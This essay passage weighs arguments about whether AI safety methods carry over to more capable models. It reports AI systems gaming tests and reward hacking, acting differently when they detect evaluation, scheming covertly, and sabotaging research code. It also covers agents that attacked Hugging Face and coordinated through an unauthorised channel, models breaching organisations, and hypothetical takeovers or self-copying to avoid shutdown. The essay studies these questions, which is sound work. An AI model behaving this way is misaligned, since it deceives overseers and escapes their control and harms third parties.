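Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption concerns the economy, and they accept that it doesn't apply to misuse. They wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. An AI system that causes harm on its own may not need to wait either. They expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during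 a developer's own test.

They were replying to Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but is much more worried about safety than they are. He grants that bubbles, lost jobs, and early years of chaos before regulation are normal for a new technology. He thinks AI differs because it has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and because it may come to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He thinks these differences could justify extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling systems that are too dangerous.

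Kapoor and Narayanan call a government's intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think such measures have large downsides and achieve little against AI. They estimate that openly published models are only months behind the best private ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands would have to control more and more of what people may publish. They recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

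Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. This could include paying experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids to protect them against computer attacks, as technology companies already do with their own systems. It could also include checking orders for synthetic DNA to guard against engineered diseases. There have been freely available tools for years that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they can examine their own systems first.

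These measures seem worthwhile on almost any view of AI, but the AI Futures Project doubts that they would work against a system much more capable than people. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not a determined national spy agency. Spy agencies don't rely on good passwords alone, and put a lot of effort into making sure that their own staff are loyal. So the AI Futures Project sees control as a way to gain time while researchers learn to build systems without harmful goals.

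Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will not give a system important powers until it has behaved well in less important roles. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not be trusted with more important work. The AI Futures Project points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after an update that nobody had properly tested. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The incident is evidence against the idea that companies always test before they deploy, but it fits the rest of the normal view quite well, since the fault was obvious and people corrected it. A system that behaved well only until it was given an important role would be a much more serious problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem.

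The examples in "AI as Normal Technology" also show that markets don't always reward safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and closed. But car crashes are easy to see, whereas researchers still argue about how much harm social media has done, and regulators were slow to act on it. If the harm from AI is hard to trace, social media is the more relevant precedent.

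Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is also hard to put into practice. It needs new laws, money, and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the American government is good at any of this. Restrictions on a few companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. So the realistic choice may be between poorly executed versions of the two policies. They also concede that restricting access could help in the short run. A few months' delay is not much use as a permanent defence, but a hospital could repair a lot of software in that time.

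### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but good evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the damage.

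The AI Futures Project uses the start of the Covid pandemic to illustrate the danger of waiting for better evidence. In early March 2020, Cowen described a division between "growthers", who extended the curve of infections, and "base-raters", who knew that the worst scenarios seldom come true. If cases double every three days, they multiply by $2^7$, or 128, in three weeks of waiting. The growthers were right that time, but this is only one case, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges other alarms that proved false, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Covid also had many precedents in earlier pandemics. It shows that a base rate can be a poor guide when something is visibly multiplying and we know how it multiplies.

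To reduce uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to disclose more, companies to report accidents, and the law to protect employees who speak up about dangers. The AI Futures Project supports these measures and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The measures make the dilemma easier because they impose little burden if the danger is small and provide evidence sooner if it is large.

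The remaining disagreement is mostly about measures that would help if one view is right and do harm if the other is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, with some caution, that governments promote the open release of AI models, because it prevents a few companies from gaining too much power and gives defenders better tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and say that governments should be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a government that has delayed a release can still allow it later. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the power to delay releases would become permanent. The limits on encryption did end, but only after years of lawsuits and lobbying, and in the meantime people went without software that would have made them safer.

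## From today's AI systems to more capable ones

Today's AI systems are a much closer precedent for advanced AI than electricity or encryption. They come from the same companies, are trained in similar ways, and already have some of the agency and generality that people cite when they call advanced AI unprecedented. If each new model differs only a little from the last, we may be able to reason about it from the previous model without relying on older technologies.

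The continuity argument runs as follows.

1. Developers will reach very capable AI through a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the one before.
2. A safety method that works on one model will usually work about as well on the next, and when it begins to fail, it will fail in small ways first.
3. People can observe these failures and correct them before they build the next model.
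4. Therefore nobody will have to trust a powerful system on evidence from a very different one.

The student who measured a pendulum only below 10 degrees could have avoided the mistake by raising the angle 10 degrees at a time. At 20 degrees the period is 0.8% longer than the small-swing formula predicts, and at 30 it is 1.7% longer, so with a good clock the student would have abandoned the formula long before reaching 170.

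Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defends the continuity argument in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects AI systems to take on more responsibility over many successive models, much as an employee moves from an intern's work to a manager's. He thinks that if models developed a tendency to act covertly, it would change gradually from one model to the next, and people would notice it in ordinary use well before any system could kill everyone. It would stay hidden only if a series of models concealed their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other things. Barak doesn't claim that all will go well, because people might explain each failure away, but they would have to miss many chances rather than one.

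*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that do the safety research themselves. At first, a system about as capable as people would have much the same task as its makers had, building a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. This keeps each step small even when people can no longer follow the work. But if a system has a flaw that nobody notices, it will still help inspect the next one. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a related strategy for early AGI, prioritizing catching and correcting models with unintended aims even if nobody knows how to prevent such aims.

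### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be one decisive test even if progress is gradual. In their book, "Before" is the time until AI systems can kill everyone and resist attempts to change their goals, and "After" is the time from then on. Developers must work out their methods Before, when people can survive a failure, and those methods must then work on the first systems After.

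The online supplement to the book compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. We could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion. The same person, no cleverer than before, could repay the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing and still steal the billion.

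Yudkowsky also gives examples of gradual processes that ended in failures nobody could correct. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground, but they lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. Their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could send new software by radio to Viking 1, an earlier Mars lander. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.

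These cases show that good engineers can fail at something new, but not how often they do, because Yudkowsky chose them as examples of failure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), he also notes that anyone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. The lack of a second chance is therefore not enough reason to think that AI safety methods are likely to fail at the critical point.

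Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of treating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try as if it meant they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand. Yet Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) said that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. A commenter on the *Irretrievability* essay argued that the question is whether people can learn enough, and another objected that nothing in the essay could settle how much they can learn. The second commenter seems right. Yudkowsky considers the change from safe experiments to superintelligence much larger than the one from NASA's test chambers to space, but the size of a change matters less than whether it affects the method. A participant in Barak's discussion observed, for example, that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

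### A threshold that nobody can see

Unlike such a machine, a system that can estimate its own chances might change its behaviour when a takeover becomes possible. Another participant in the same discussion imagined an AI system whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try as soon as it believes the chance is 23%. Its power grows smoothly, but it makes no attempt for 22 days. Developers might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If it failed, they could study it, but they would have taken an 18% risk of losing everything to get one result.

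Barak replied that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. With many copies and several companies, he argued, some systems would probably act too early and get caught. Ryan Greenblatt thought people would probably be able to study systems that hide their intentions, but that this could easily go badly. Suppose all systems above some level of ability can wait undetected, and a takeover becomes possible only at a higher level. Researchers could then study only the systems below the first level, which might differ from the others because they are bad at hiding. If a new training method made the bad behaviour disappear, the researchers could not be sure whether they had removed it or taught the system to conceal it.

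More capable models could also be more dangerous even if they hide nothing. Suppose a safety method works equally well on every model, leaving each with aims that differ from ours by the same small amount. A model that can do little will still be mostly helpful, but one that can rearrange the world to suit its aims might leave no room for people. This argument depends on small differences having large effects when a system pursues its aims hard enough, which is disputed. If small differences do have such effects, developers would have to keep improving the method just to keep the danger constant.

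Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable, and then have to rely on it in situations where it would not be. He names five things that make this harder:

- People may not be able to judge whether a system's behaviour in a test was good.
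- They may be unable to produce good behaviour even when they can recognise it, as with chatbots that users still trick into breaking their rules.
- They may have no access to some of the conditions that matter, such as tasks that take many months.
- The system may be working against them.
- They may not understand how it reaches its decisions.

AI systems become harder to test safely as they become more capable. A system that was very good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to, so developers would have fewer safe tests at a time when they needed more.

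Carlsmith still doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, though this has never been tested. An AI system also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one we can imagine. And researchers can run far more experiments on an AI system than on a person, changing one detail at a time and repeating the test after each stage of training. If they can ensure that the system isn't faking good behaviour to hide its aims, Carlsmith thinks the rest becomes much easier, because they can look for similar changes of behaviour when the stakes are low.

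In his earlier essay, he also argues that people should try to make sure no single AI system is ever able to take over. They might do this by keeping power spread out and defences strong. But the defences would probably include other AI systems, which might be able to take over together, so people would also need to prevent them from coordinating.

### Twenty models

A small calculation shows how much repeated testing can achieve. Suppose researchers find that a certain kind of training stops a model from lying about its work. The finding has a 95% chance of carrying over from each model to the next, independently of the other steps. If nobody tests it again, the chance that it still holds after twenty steps is

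$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Suppose that developers test every new model, and catch and repair 90% of the failures before they do serious harm. The chance of an unrepaired failure is then $0.05 \times 0.1$, or 0.5% per step. The table also includes two cases in which the last step leads to a system that could take over, so testing at that step comes too late to help.

| Testing | Chance of no unrepaired failure in 20 steps |
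|---|---|
| None after the first model | 36% |
| Catches 90% of failures at every step | 90% |
| Catches 90% at the first 19 steps and none at the last | 86% |
| The same, but the last step is a larger change with a 50% chance of carrying over | 45% |

Testing makes a great difference, as Barak would expect. One untested step lowers the chance of success only from 90% to 86%, provided it resembles the others. In the last row, the first nineteen steps hardly matter, and the result depends mostly on the 50% chance of success at the twentieth. Barak and Yudkowsky can agree about all the earlier models and still disagree completely about that number.

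The steps are unlikely to be independent. One underlying fact might determine whether the finding holds for every model, in which case the chance without further testing could be close to 95%. Test failures can also be correlated. If models learn to conceal a fault, the same tests may miss it at every later step, and the first row then applies.

Surviving the first dangerous system would not be enough, because people would go on to build others. A commenter on the *Irretrievability* essay pointed out that disaster is eventually certain if the risks are independent and the risk from the $n$th system falls only in proportion to $1/n$. But with a 5% risk from the first system, 2.5% from the second and so on, people would still have better than even odds of surviving half a million systems. If the risk stayed at 5% per system, the odds would fall below even at the fourteenth.

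### A coin at the end of the level

Nobody has measured how often safety findings carry over to more capable models, but experiments have shown several ways behaviour does and doesn't carry over to new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

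The agent received a reward for reaching the coin, but in training it earned the same reward by going to the end of the level, because the coin was there. Training on more levels like these could not have distinguished the two aims. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Unlike the comparison with human evolution, the experiment used an AI system trained in the ordinary way.

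Both sides can use this result. An agent can perform perfectly in training while pursuing the wrong aim. But the aim became obvious as soon as researchers moved the coin, and adding some training levels with the coin elsewhere largely corrected it. They could do this because they had thought of the coin's position, and because an agent that runs past a coin harms nobody. They can't test in the same way whether a system would take over the world.

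Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the code was the same but the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as a way of writing code.

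In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect with tasks like those the company uses in real training. Once a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage research code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

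Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in models that narrow training had made misaligned. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model a set of rules against deceiving people. On tasks unlike those in the training, the share of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. This result supports the continuity argument, but it concerns new tasks for the same model, not a more capable model with more to gain from deception.

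### When a model recognises the test

The o3 result is harder to interpret because the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably taking a test. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In Barak's discussion, one of his co-authors on the study disagreed with him about what to expect if safety methods fail. The co-author thought the observed rate of bad behaviour would go to zero by default, which would look like progress.

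Other models can also distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models records from both. When comparing a random test record with a random record of real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, so models had room to improve.

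A system can behave differently under test without having aims of its own. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have missed this, and researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly use people and other AI systems to monitor how models behave in real use, though this has had mixed success so far. It also helps only if a problem appears while there is still time to act on it.

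A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, however closely the test copies the task, just as a person drives more carefully during a driving test. Recognising the test doesn't mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Kokotajlo argued in reply to Barak that developers' tests will catch some unwanted aims and miss others, so a series of models may improve in "apparent alignment" while the faults that the tests miss get worse. Barak's expectation that failures will grow visibly is more likely to hold for faults that don't depend on whether a model thinks it is being watched.

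### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 misbehaved during a test. According to METR's investigation, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

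Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that AI systems would pursue their goals in ways their developers did not intend. Finding out how the scoring works helps an agent get a high score, just as money or access would help a system with almost any goal. Barak had predicted that failures would grow and become visible long before one could kill everyone. Both views made an incident of this kind likely, so it does little to decide between them. It is much stronger evidence against the view that AI would remain a passive tool.

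Kokotajlo had made a more specific prediction. He did not expect an AI system to scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre and get caught before another system did the same and succeeded. If he expected such failed attempts, he wrote, he would think that people would have several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful. The attack on Hugging Face falls well short of a data-centre takeover, since the agents attacked an outside company and seem to have been pursuing a test score. But people survived this large failure and could study it, so by Kokotajlo's reasoning it is slightly encouraging as well as alarming.

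The attack is most relevant to whether people can keep AI systems isolated from each other. Carlsmith had suggested that systems capable of taking over together might be unable to coordinate without unmonitored channels. About 700 agents found a way to coordinate even though their developer believed they were isolated. Better isolation may be possible, but a plan that depends on it now needs evidence that it works against systems that are trying to communicate.

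This case is much weaker evidence about concealment. The agents left an enormous record, and people traced the attack to them within about a week. A system that could hide its aims for years would have to be far better at hiding what it does. We also learn only about incidents that people detect, so a list of clumsy attacks doesn't show that every attack is clumsy. The case provides no evidence that the agents had aims that would outlast the test. It does show that an aim as limited as getting a good score can lead to an attack on a third party.

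Another developer, Anthropic, had similar trouble. It disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations since April during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the tests had been misconfigured, which makes these cases partly human mistakes. But the continuity argument relies on developers running tests properly at every step, so their mistakes are relevant to it too.

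It also relies on developers to act on what they find. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that people will pass several checkpoints at which they can stop a dangerous AI system. They give little weight to checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, because it could anticipate being switched off and copy itself first. They find earlier checkpoints more promising, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. As evidence, they note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

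The events of 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. So a company can stop at a checkpoint without an agreement, at least for a while and after a visible failure. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts still apply to dangers that experts cannot agree on or that nobody has seen.

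Tests of successive models check more directly whether repairs are keeping up. The UK's AI Security Institute tested, entirely in simulation, whether models would attack targets outside their assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Barak's prediction that people would see failures grow, and it counts against the hope that each model will be better behaved than the last. But the test counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may come partly from greater skill. To separate skill from inclination, researchers would also have to count how often each model began an attack it could not finish.
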